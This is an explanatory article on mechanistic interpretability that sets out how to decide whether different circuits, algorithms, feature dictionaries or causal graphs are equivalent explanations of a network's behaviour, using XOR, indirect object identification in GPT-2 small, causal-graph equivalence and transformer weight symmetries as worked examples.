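# Equivalent mechanistic explanations: deciding when different bases, circuits or causal graphs describe the same behaviour

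## What a mechanistic explanation claims, and why several can fit

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network is a claim about which parts of the network produce a behaviour and what algorithm those parts carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for such explanations, read and alter the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output, whereas behavioural testing examines only the input and output. Many of them hope to use the results to predict, correct and audit AI systems. They have repeatedly found that more than one explanation of the same behaviour passes the same tests. Some of these explanations are the same explanation written in different notation, while others contradict each other. The vocabulary needed to tell these cases apart is easiest to learn on two small tasks.

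### Two small tasks

Exclusive or (XOR) takes two inputs A and B, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is (A or B) and not (A and B), which checks that at least one input is 1, then rules out the case where both are. We call this the not-both formula. Another way, which we call the one-alone formula, is (A and not B) or (B and not A). It checks for A alone and for B alone, and returns 1 if either check succeeds. Here is every value each formula computes on the way to its result.

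| A | B | A or B | A and B | Not-both result | A and not B | B and not A | One-alone result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The result columns agree in every row, so no test of inputs and outputs can separate the formulas, but the intermediate columns differ. In the not-both formula, the inputs 0,1 and 1,0 give the same intermediate values (1 and 0), so the rest of the calculation doesn't depend on which input was on. The one-alone formula gives different intermediate values for those two cases, but it gives two zeros for both 0,0 and 1,1, which have different intermediate values in the not-both formula.

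The other task, indirect object identification (IOI), asks a language model to continue a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, does this. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. Three steps are enough to do the task: find the names so far (John, Mary, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over.

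*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI partly because the answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), which makes success easy to score. But GPT-2 small reached only 79.7% in the paper's own run. The model is the same, so the gap presumably comes from the prompts or the scoring rule. "The behaviour" is therefore a little less definite than it sounds.

### Parts, and ways of testing them

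A network passes its input through a series of layers, and the numbers a layer produces on a given input are its activations. A layer with two neurons, which each produce one number, might have the activations (3, 1). A direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers. Multiplying the activations and the direction entry by entry and adding the results measures how strongly the activations point along that direction. For (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), this gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Researchers look at directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that a concept sometimes corresponds instead to a direction across many neurons.

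A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary model that learns a long list of directions, its dictionary, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. With (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the dictionary, it could write (3, 1) as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). Each entry of the dictionary is a feature, which consists of the direction it writes and the inputs on which it is active. (Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any structure among the activations that corresponds to a concept.)

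GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons, which transform the information at each position separately. Each head and perceptron reads from the residual stream, a running sum, and adds its output to it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in all.

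A network's computation graph shows its components as dots and the flow of information between them as arrows. A circuit is a subgraph claimed to produce a behaviour. For IOI, Wang and colleagues propose a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. These include duplicate token heads, which mark that "John" has occurred before; S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which turn attention away from "John"; and name mover heads, which copy the remaining name to the output.

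A causal graph also has dots and arrows, but its dots are variables, and an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. In the causal graph of the not-both formula, A and B each have one arrow to "A or B" and another to "A and B", and those two variables each have an arrow to the result.

Graphs like these imply predictions about interventions, in which a researcher sets an internal value by hand and observes what changes downstream. One kind of intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with another value. For instance, a researcher can set the output of a name mover head to zero and check whether the model still prefers "Mary". The result can depend on the replacement value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, an arbitrary value, and suspected that later components rely on a head's average output. They instead used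 the average over sentences of the same template with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes the information about which name was repeated. In one of the experiments in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling, which writes in values from other inputs, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

An interchange intervention copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, the not-both formula gives 0 on the input 1,1, but if we overwrite "A and B" with 0, its value on the input 1,0, the result becomes 1. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, do the same with attention heads on IOI. They take two prompts that differ in the repeated name, so that the correct answer is "Mary" for one and "John" for the other, the donor. At the last word of the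 Mary prompt, they replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads with those from the donor run. They count a success if the model now prefers "John", and reliable success means that those heads carry the answer.

### Where, what, and the map between them

An explanation in this vocabulary has two parts, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call the "where" (the circuit) and the "what" (the algorithm) in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. An alignment map connects them. It specifies which activations stand for each variable in the algorithm, and which activation values count as each value of that variable. For a small network that computes XOR, the map might assign "A or B" to a particular neuron and count outputs above 0.5 as 1 and the rest as 0.

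Méloux and colleagues require the map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables to be consistent, meaning that reading the variables off the activations and then running one step of the algorithm must give the same result as running one step of the network and then reading off the variables. For causal claims, they also require that an interchange intervention on the algorithm and the matching one on the network lead to the same output.

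The alignment map can change what a neuron is taken to compute, but it is easy to forget because a diagram with labelled neurons shows only its outcome. In one of the XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues examined, a neuron counts as an "or" gate if the cutoff separating 0 from 1 is 0.777, and as a "first but not second" gate if the cutoff is 0.987. Both readings belong to complete, consistent interpretations of the same circuit.

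Researchers can start from either half of an explanation. Wang and colleagues worked where-then-what, first tracing important heads backwards from the output and then asking what each group does. The opposite order, what-then-where, starts from a proposed algorithm and searches the activations for places that could represent its variables. Either order can produce competing explanations at each stage. A where-then-what search may find two circuits that reproduce the behaviour, or two interpretations of one circuit. A what-then-where search may find two algorithms that fit, or two places for one algorithm.

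### Four kinds of disagreement

Two explanations of the same behaviour can differ in notation, location, algorithm or level of detail. Whether both can be true depends on how they differ.

Two explanations can differ only in notation. One researcher writes the not-both formula, and another writes not ((A and B) or not (A or B)). Méloux and colleagues list the two as separate formulas that fit one of their XOR networks, but they fit at the same neurons. A neuron that stands for "not (A and B)" in one explanation stands for "A and B" in the other, with 0 and 1 swapped. Flipping the labels turns either explanation into the other, so they are true or false together, and no experiment can decide between them. Changing the axes along which one measures activation vectors can produce an equally empty disagreement.

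Explanations that differ in location are harder to judge. In that same network, the variable "A or B" fits the first and third neurons of the first hidden layer equally well. Méloux and colleagues class these two explanations as incompatible because they put the causal path from input to output in different places. That is right if each explanation means that the variable is found only at its neuron. But if each means only that one can read and alter the value there, both can be true, since a network may hold the same value in two places.

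GPT-2 small has a related kind of redundancy. Wang and colleagues found backup name mover heads, which normally don't copy the right name to the output but start to when the regular name mover heads are knocked out. A list of the heads that copy the name in the intact model therefore differs from a list of the heads that can copy it, but the two lists are compatible.

The not-both and one-alone formulas both describe XOR correctly as a function, but they describe different algorithms. The not-both formula's intermediate values are the same for inputs 0,1 and 1,0 but differ between 0,0 and 1,1; the pattern is reversed for the one-alone formula. Renaming the values cannot turn one grouping into the other, so the formulas conflict as explanations of how one set of neurons, under one alignment map, computes its output. Both could hold of a single network only if it ran the two computations side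 by side, or if a change of alignment map meant that the formulas were no longer about the same variables.

When two explanations differ only in level of detail, both can be true and normally should be. "Discard any name that occurs twice" is one of the three steps in the short algorithm for IOI. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, duplicate token heads detect the repetition directly, and induction heads produce the same signal with help from previous token heads. The short algorithm omits these details but is consistent with them. We still need to check that the two levels match. If the heads turned out never to suppress the repeated name, the short algorithm would be false as an explanation of GPT-2 small, even if it predicted the answers well.

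Explanations can differ without conflicting when they are answers to different questions. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a whole task, which researchers test on a dataset of prompts, from circuits for a single prompt. The two kinds of circuit can contain different parts and both be right. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as conflicting only when they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network.

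### What hangs on the word "the"

Published work often passes over these distinctions. Méloux and colleagues collected phrases such as "discover the circuit" and "the curve circuit" from well-known papers, including Wang and colleagues', but they know of no work on circuits that explicitly states uniqueness as an assumption. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) argues that asking for "the circuit" behind a capability presupposes a single answer, and that there isn't one across the families of billion-parameter models it compares. It compares this to sight, for which vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods use different protein families.

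That argument concerns different networks, so it doesn't rule out a unique circuit inside each one. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different, interchangeable circuits within Pythia models (an open family of language models) of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Suppose an auditor finds a few heads that carry an unwanted behaviour, calls them "the mechanism" in a report, and removes them. The behaviour stops if no other heads can produce it, but some of it may well survive if the model has backup heads, as GPT-2 small does for IOI. In that case, "the mechanism" overstated what the auditor had found.

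The claim that a model has N features is open to a similar objection, because whoever trains an SAE chooses the length of the dictionary. It is usually a multiple of the length of the activation vectors. For vectors of 1,000 numbers, a multiple of 8 gives 8,000 entries and a multiple of 32 gives 32,000. The entries themselves can also be disputed. The vector (3, 1), written above as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), is also 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), and both versions use two active directions and have no error. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features. They also argue that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

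Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it predicts a network's behaviour and lets people control it, even if a rival explanation would serve equally well. This seems right for an engineer who wants to steer an output. It is much less satisfactory for someone who has to certify that a model lacks a certain mechanism, because a mechanism missing from one valid description may appear in another.

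## Decide what the explanations must agree on

An engineer and an auditor need different things from an explanation, so they can disagree about whether two explanations are equivalent and both be right. A claim of equivalence therefore means little unless it states the standard used. It is best to choose that standard before seeing any results, because almost any two explanations are equivalent under a loose enough one.

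### The four parts of a standard

A standard consists of the inputs on which to compare the explanations, the interventions to allow, a measure of agreement and a tolerance.

Whether two explanations agree can depend on the choice of inputs, even for a task as simple as IOI. The rules "output the second name" and "output the name that occurs once" both give "Mary" for "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". They agree on every prompt where the repeated name comes first. They disagree on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the second-name rule gives "John" and the occurs-once rule gives "Mary".

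Explanations are observationally equivalent if they make the same predictions on every input considered, with no intervention. They are causally equivalent with respect to a stated set of interventions if they also make the same predictions under every intervention in that set. Each intervention has to be specified precisely. For example, "ablate this head" doesn't specify what replaces the head's output, and whether two explanations count as equivalent can depend on whether the replacement is zeros or resampled values.

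It also helps to describe interventions as changes to the network's activations, because two explanations may use different variables, and "set 'A and B' to 0" may mean nothing in one of them. Each explanation has an alignment map, which translates a change in activations into a change in its own variables. Sometimes a change has no counterpart in those variables, for instance when a researcher ablates a head that one of the circuits leaves out. One can then count the omission as a prediction of no effect, or exclude that intervention from the comparison. Counting it is stricter, and seems fairer for a circuit that someone claims is complete.

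Méloux and colleagues measure agreement by circuit error, the share of inputs on which a circuit and the full model give different outputs. They also mention the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose one explanation of IOI predicts probabilities of 0.9 for "Mary" and 0.1 for "John", and another predicts 0.55 and 0.45. Both rank "Mary" first. The KL divergence from the first distribution to the second is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.45), or about 0.29, but in the other direction it is about 0.41. With a tolerance of 0.3, whether the explanations count as agreeing would depend on which one is put first. A symmetric measure, such as the largest difference between the two sets of probabilities (0.35 here), avoids this.

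The tolerance is the largest disagreement that one is prepared to ignore. To put the four parts together, write D for the set of inputs, I for the set of interventions (including "change nothing"), d for the measure of disagreement and ε for the tolerance. Let E(x, i) be the output that explanation E predicts for input x under intervention i. Then E₁ and E₂ meet the standard if

d(E₁(x, i), E₂(x, i)) ≤ ε for every x in D and every i in I.

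When ε is 0, this definition sorts explanations into equivalence classes. Each class contains all the explanations that count as the same under the standard, and an invariant is a statement that is true of every explanation in a class. An explanation is identifiable if the stated evidence and assumptions determine it uniquely. A single feature, such as a particular arrow, can be identifiable even when the rest of the explanation is not.

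The definition compares explanations only with each other, so two explanations can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Each still has to pass its own tests against the network.

### Adding tests can only split a class

Suppose a researcher adds interventions to I to form a larger set J. Two explanations that agree under everything in J also agree under everything in I, because J contains I. Every class under J therefore lies inside a single class under I, so the added interventions can split classes but not merge them. The same argument applies to extra inputs.

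For example, "A or B" and XOR give the same results on the inputs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). If (1,1) is added, they are no longer equivalent, because "A or B" gives 1 and XOR gives 0. Adding more inputs cannot make them equivalent again, because the definition requires agreement in every case.

The argument fails for averages. Suppose two circuits give different outputs on 6 of 100 prompts, and the standard allows a disagreement rate of 5%. The circuits fail, but if we add 100 prompts on which they agree, the rate falls to 3% and they pass. Circuit error is also an average, so anyone reporting it needs to include the prompt set, and preferably the worst cases. The argument also requires keeping the old tests when adding new ones. Replacing a test can merge classes, as a causal graph example below will show.

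Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, apply the same idea but limit the size of the interventions. They measure size by how far an intervention moves the variables from their observed values, and they compare models on all permitted interventions up to the limit. Raising the limit makes the equivalence classes finer.

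Their experiments show that observation alone can fail to distinguish two explanations. Each image contains three handwritten digits. The labelling rule selects the left of the other two digits if the first is below 5, and the right one otherwise. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the observed images, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network that uses shape and a network that uses colour give the same answers. Ordinary image networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when a single digit was edited, they disagreed with the labelling rule applied to the digits' shapes 26% of the time, because they had learned to use colour. More images of the same kind could not have revealed this. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, the disagreement fell to 3%, so more varied inputs partly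 substituted for interventions.

Some classes will still contain several explanations after all the allowed tests. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose criteria for choosing between explanations, including simplicity and success on data that wasn't available when the explanation was formed. New data is a further test and may split the class. Simplicity can be a good reason to work with one explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard it as a sign of truth, but the other explanations still fit the evidence.

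### A tolerance above zero

Agreement within a tolerance is not transitive, so it doesn't sort explanations into classes. Suppose three explanations predict that an intervention gives "John" a probability of 0, 0.04 and 0.08 respectively. With a tolerance of 0.05, the first agrees with the second and the second agrees with the third, but the first doesn't agree with the third.

The problem arises only when the comparison allows some tolerance. Two explanations can then differ by more than the tolerance on a test while a third, whose result lies between theirs, matches both. With zero tolerance, no third explanation can match two that give different results.

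One remedy is to compare every explanation with a fixed reference, normally the network's own output. If the network outputs 0.04, all three explanations pass. If it outputs 0, the one that predicts 0.08 fails. Two explanations that pass can still differ from each other by up to twice the tolerance, which is 0.10 here. A tolerance of 0.025 from the reference would keep every pair within 0.05. Both limits hold for ordinary distances but not for KL divergence.

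The alternative is to report clusters in which every pair of explanations agrees within the tolerance. Here the explanations that predict 0 and 0.04 form one cluster, and those that predict 0.04 and 0.08 form another. A report should show that the clusters overlap instead of assigning the middle explanation to only one of them. Building clusters by linking neighbours would be a mistake, because a row of 26 explanations, each 0.04 from the next, would put predictions of 0 and 1 in the same cluster.

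Khanzadeh and colleagues combine the two remedies. Their procedure starts with all the candidate explanations that fit the observations. It repeatedly performs an intervention on which two candidates differ by more than 0.05 and discards those that fail to predict the result. It stops when no remaining pair differs by more than 0.05 on any permitted intervention, so the remaining candidates form a cluster. If the original candidates included a correct description of the network, that description remains, and every other remaining candidate is within 0.05 of the truth for all permitted interventions. With interventions limited to half the colour range, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image across 15 small networks. The guarantee held in all 1,728 runs where the candidates included a correct description.

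The procedure can fail badly when every candidate makes the same mistake. In three further networks, a separate component read the first digit and selected the left or right digit, bypassing the unit that every candidate identified as responsible. Setting that unit changed nothing, but the candidates all agreed about what it should do, so the procedure had no basis for choosing that test. When Khanzadeh and colleagues allowed interventions on the unit and set the price limit at 1, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of these false guarantees. A comparison of rival explanations should therefore include some random tests on which the rivals agree. These networks were also easier to study than a language model would be, because each had one known unit per digit and nobody had to search for the alignment map.

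### Observation, intervention and the same case again

Suppose two measured quantities, X and Y, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. X could cause Y, with Y equal to 0.5 × X plus independent noise of variance 0.75, or Y could cause X, with X equal to 0.5 × Y plus independent noise of the same variance. If the noise is Gaussian, the two models produce the same distribution of data. Both also predict a mean of 1 for Y after observing that X is 2.

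The two models predict different results if someone sets X to 2. If X causes Y, the mean of Y becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1. If Y causes X, setting X by hand removes Y's effect on X, and the mean of Y stays at 0. Repeating this intervention often enough to estimate the mean of Y distinguishes the two models, which no amount of observation could do. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) has a similar pair, in which setting one variable to 3 gives the other a mean of 0 or 1.5, depending on the model. It also describes models that agree as long as the interventions are on a third variable, so a claim that models are "equivalent under intervention" should always specify the interventions.

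Models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. Let B be a fair coin toss that a researcher doesn't track, and A a value that the researcher can set. In one model the output is A XOR B, and in the other it is B. Whatever the value of A, the output is 1 half the time in both models, so an experiment that records averages cannot distinguish them. But if A was 0 and B was 1 in a particular case, both models give an output of 1, and they disagree about what the output would have been had A been 1. It would have been 0 in the XOR model and 1 in the other.

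*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) shows that two models with the same causal graph and the same observational distribution agree under all interventions if the noise terms are independent. Counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in a particular case, also depend on the joint distribution of the outcomes with and without the intervention when the noise is held fixed. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) gives examples of models that agree under intervention but differ on counterfactual questions. *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) characterises each of its levels of agreement by the quantities that stay the same when one model in a class replaces another.

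In a neural network, B is usually another part of the prompt, so a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a change to A and see whether the output changes. Averaging the results over prompts loses this information. In the XOR example, A changes the output every time, but its average effect is zero.

### Causal graphs that fit the same data

When the explanations are causal graphs, we can work out the equivalence classes from the shape of the graphs. For example, if three variables have links between X and Y and between Y and Z, the arrows can point in four ways.

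| Graph | X and Z overall | X and Z when Y is known | Links left after setting Y | Links left after setting X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain X → Y → Z | dependent | independent | Y–Z | X–Y, Y–Z |
| Chain X ← Y ← Z | dependent | independent | X–Y | Y–Z |
| Fork X ← Y → Z | dependent | independent | X–Y, Y–Z | Y–Z |
| Collider X → Y ← Z | independent | dependent | none | X–Y, Y–Z |

In both chains and in the fork, all the association between X and Z passes through Y, so it disappears once we know Y. In the collider, X and Z are independent but become associated once we know Y. For example, two dice are independent, but if we know that their sum is 7, one die determines the other. We can therefore distinguish the collider from the other three graphs by observation, but not those three from each other.

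Two causal graphs without loops are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same pattern of independence, exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same unshielded colliders. An unshielded collider is a variable with two causes that have no link between them. Verma and Pearl proved this general rule in 1990, and the statement here follows Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*.

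One drawing, the essential graph, can represent a whole class. It has an arrow wherever every member has that arrow, and a plain line wherever the members disagree about the direction. The essential graph of the chains and the fork is X — Y — Z, and that of the collider is the collider itself. (The same convention, in which a drawing commits itself only to what all the members share, is a useful model for reporting other kinds of explanation.)

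Hauser and Bühlmann extended the rule to interventions. Setting a variable by hand removes the arrows that point into it, because its usual causes no longer determine its value. Two Markov equivalent graphs remain equivalent if, for each experiment, they still have the same links after this removal. The last two columns of the table apply the rule. Setting Y leaves different links in the two chains and the fork, so it separates all three. Setting X separates X → Y → Z from the others, but the chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork remain equivalent because both keep only the link between Y and Z. Their essential graph is now X ← Y — Z, so we know that Y causes X but not which way the arrow between Y and Z points.

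In longer chains, the choice of which variable to intervene on makes a large difference. Suppose observational data show that nine variables form a chain but leave the direction of every arrow undetermined. There are then nine possible graphs, one for each variable that could be the source from which all the arrows lead away. Intervening on the true source identifies the whole graph. Intervening on the fifth variable identifies the graph if that variable is the source, and otherwise leaves four possibilities. Intervening on a variable at one end may leave eight.

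These results require that each variable is left alone in at least one experiment. Hauser and Bühlmann give a two-variable example of what goes wrong otherwise. If a researcher always sets X and never observes the undisturbed system, the graph X ← Y looks the same as a graph with no link, because X and Y show no dependence in either graph once X is set by hand. Observing the undisturbed system would have distinguished the two graphs. This is the case mentioned earlier, in which replacing a test, instead of adding one, merges two classes.

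### What carries over to neural networks

Researchers developed much of this theory for systems whose wiring they can't see, but the wiring of a neural network is known. The same input and settings also give the same activations every time. Within a forward pass, the computation of one output from one input, a later layer cannot affect an earlier one. Researchers therefore don't need Markov equivalence to work out which way information flows between layers.

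The causal order of high-level variables can still be ambiguous. Suppose an explanation of IOI has the variables "John is the repeated name" and "Mary is the answer", and a researcher can read both off the same layer. In prompts that mention only John and Mary, the two variables always have the same value. The researcher can't tell from the data or the order of the layers whether the network derives one from the other or gets both from an earlier signal. To find out, they have to change the activations that represent one variable and see whether the other changes too, which is the idea behind interchange tests of proposed algorithms.

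Graphs that researchers infer from co-activation have the same problem. If an SAE feature in layer 5 and another in layer 8 tend to be active together, the earlier one may cause the later one, or something in layer 3 may cause both. Within a forward pass, the later feature cannot cause the earlier one, and two features that an SAE reads from the same activation vector cannot cause each other. If two features from the same vector co-activate, there must be another reason, such as a common cause or the way the SAE divides up the vector. The Verma and Pearl criterion assumes that the graph includes all common causes, which is rarely safe for a graph made from a selection of features.

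Methods that infer graphs from data normally also assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph and not from a coincidence in the numbers. XOR violates this assumption. If A and B are independent fair coin tosses, A XOR B is independent of each one taken alone, although both affect it. A method that draws a link only where two variables are correlated would therefore leave out both arrows. *Jointly interventional and observational data* (2013) assumes faithfulness in the interventional data as well as the observational data, so including interventions does not automatically remove the problem. The backup heads in GPT-2 small cause a related problem. They take over when the name mover heads are knocked out, so the change in the output can understate what the name movers normally contribute.

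If component Y always copies component X exactly, observation alone cannot show whether a later component Z reads X or Y. Hauser and Bühlmann exclude such cases by assuming that every combination of values can occur, although they conjecture that their notion of equivalence holds without this assumption. In a neural network, an experimenter can test this directly by changing Y while holding X fixed and checking whether Z changes.

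### Fitting the standard to the claim

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability papers should state such standards openly. They ask researchers to specify the estimand (the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly), the interventions it involves, and the equivalence class that the evidence leaves open. They define an estimand as identifiable up to an equivalence class if it is constant within each class and differs between classes. Measuring it then shows which class contains the correct explanation, but not which member of the class is correct.

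They classify estimands by the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder: observational, interventional and counterfactual. Their main example is refusal. On the observational rung, if the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then information about refusal is present at that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. On the interventional rung, if overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the tested conditions. This does not show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). The counterfactual rung concerns what change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt on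 which it complied.

Joshi and colleagues say that copying activations between runs normally gives only interventional evidence, because counterfactual claims need a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. They leave open when such copying in transformers amounts to a true counterfactual. Their view seems too strict for claims about the activations themselves, because a deterministic network is its own structural model, and rerunning a prompt with one activation changed holds the rest of the setup fixed. Their point is stronger for high-level claims such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", because someone first has to decide which activations count as recognising harm, and different alignment maps may give different answers.

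Evidence can fall short of a claim in two ways. It may come from too low a rung, or it may come from the right rung but fit several explanations. For example, an experiment can show that changing one set of attention heads changes the output. This is the right kind of evidence for a causal claim, but it doesn't rule out that changing another set would have the same effect.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of each method with the rung suggested by the wording. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% could be read as claiming more than the method supports. Language models did the main annotation, while people set the definitions and organised checks on a sample, and agreement between the models was moderate. The study counted "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that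 the information can be read off. Hedges such as "may encode" did not lower the score. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the 12 claims that went beyond their methods only because of conventional wording, the share fell to 47%. The study is evidence of loose language in the field but, as they stress, does not show that the papers' findings are wrong.

How closely explanations must agree depends on what they are used for. According to Joshi and colleagues, sorting inputs into two categories requires a description of the activations only up to an affine change (a reversible linear mixing of the axes plus a shift), because a flat boundary can still separate the categories after the change. Steering requires the right subspace for a concept but not particular axes within it. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual elements. They offer these as minimum requirements and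 leave it to experiments to determine whether meeting them is enough in practice.

The inputs must also suit the use. Joshi and colleagues borrow the term transportability from causal inference for the question of when an effect found in one setting will hold in another. They cite model edits that revert when someone paraphrases the prompt, and probes (simple classifiers that read information off activations) that fail on new kinds of data. They apply the same reasoning to judging interpretability by success on a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Such success supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. An auditor whose verdict has to cover prompts that nobody has written yet needs to rule those out, though an engineer who steers one product on a narrow range of prompts may never need to.

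## Remove differences that come only from the choice of coordinates

Many settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function, though their activations can be completely different. A weight symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves every output the same. If a weight symmetry turns one explanation into another, the two explanations differ only in notation.

### Changes of weights that leave the function alone

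A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) computes y = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ applies the same activation function to each neuron separately. Let P be a matrix that reorders the entries of a vector. Replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ reorders the hidden neurons but leaves the output unchanged, because σ(Pz) = Pσ(z) and PᵀP is the identity. Neuron 7 in one copy of a network may therefore correspond to neuron 212 in another.

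ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. For any c above 0, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing its contribution to the next layer. With an incoming weight of 2, no bias, an outgoing weight of 3 and an input of 1, the neuron contributes 2 × 3 = 6. With c = 10, its activation is ten times as large, but it still contributes 20 × 0.3 = 6.

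Llama and Qwen, two families of open models, use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, SiLU(g) × u. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, but we can't rescale g and compensate in the outgoing weights as we can with ReLU. We can instead multiply the weights that produce u by any c except 0 and divide the outgoing weights by c without changing the model's output. Since c can be −1, the sign of such a neuron's activation is a convention, but flipping it doesn't change which inputs share a sign.

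An attention head compares a query vector W_Q xᵢ from one position with a key vector W_K xⱼ from another. Their dot product, the attention score, is xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K xⱼ. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K. The scores don't change, because

(MW_Q)ᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀW_K = W_QᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀW_K = W_QᵀW_K.

The head then moves W_O W_V xⱼ to the other position, where W_V holds the value weights and W_O the output weights. Replacing W_V with NW_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ leaves that product alone for any invertible N. (Any biases on the queries, keys or values have to change along with the weights.)

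The last symmetry is a rotation of the whole residual stream. We can multiply everything written to the stream by a rotation matrix Q and replace every matrix W that reads from it with WQᵀ. If the stream vector was originally r, a component that used to receive Wr now receives WQᵀQr, which equals Wr because QᵀQ is the identity.

### Limits from normalisation and position encoding

Transformers rescale the residual stream before each component takes it as input, which restricts the changes of coordinates we can make. Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The root mean square depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. The gains depend on the axes, but we can absorb them into the weights applied next. Any rotation is then allowed, but invertible matrices in general are not, because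 they can change lengths.

GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the entries. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and a later component adds the two entries, so its readout direction is (1, 1). Layer normalisation turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), and the readout gives 0. Along axes turned by 45 degrees, the same activation is (2√2, −√2) and the readout direction is (√2, 0). Normalisation again produces (1, −1), but the readout now gives √2. Once the gains have been removed, layer normalisation allows only rotations that keep the line through (1, 1, …, 1) in place. Subtracting the mean in advance from everything that writes to the stream makes layer normalisation equivalent to RMSNorm, which allows the other rotations too.

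Rotary position encoding, which Llama and Qwen use, restricts the choice of the matrix M between queries and keys. It divides the query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the position in the text, at a different speed for each pair. The score becomes xᵢᵀW_QᵀR_d W_K xⱼ, where R_d is the rotation for a distance of d positions. M must now satisfy MᵀR_d(M⁻¹)ᵀ = R_d for every d, and only matrices that rotate and rescale each pair separately do this. For a head with 64 query coordinates, this cuts the freedom from 4,096 numbers to 64, an angle and a scale for each of 32 pairs. Rotary encoding doesn't change the values, so the freedom between value and output weights is unaffected.

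### Compare what the change cannot alter

We can check whether a disagreement is only about coordinates by first naming the symmetry that might account for it, then comparing quantities that this symmetry cannot change.

| Change of weights | What it alters | What it cannot alter |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | The number of each neuron | The collection of neurons, each with its incoming and outgoing weights |
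| Scaling a ReLU neuron | The size of its activation | Its incoming weights times its outgoing weights; the inputs on which it is active |
| Matrix between query and key | Query and key vectors | W_QᵀW_K, or W_QᵀR_d W_K for every distance d with rotary encoding |
| Matrix between value and output | W_V and W_O separately | W_O W_V; the span the head reads and the span it writes |
| Rotation of the residual stream | Every coordinate in the stream | Lengths, angles and the singular values of W_O W_V |

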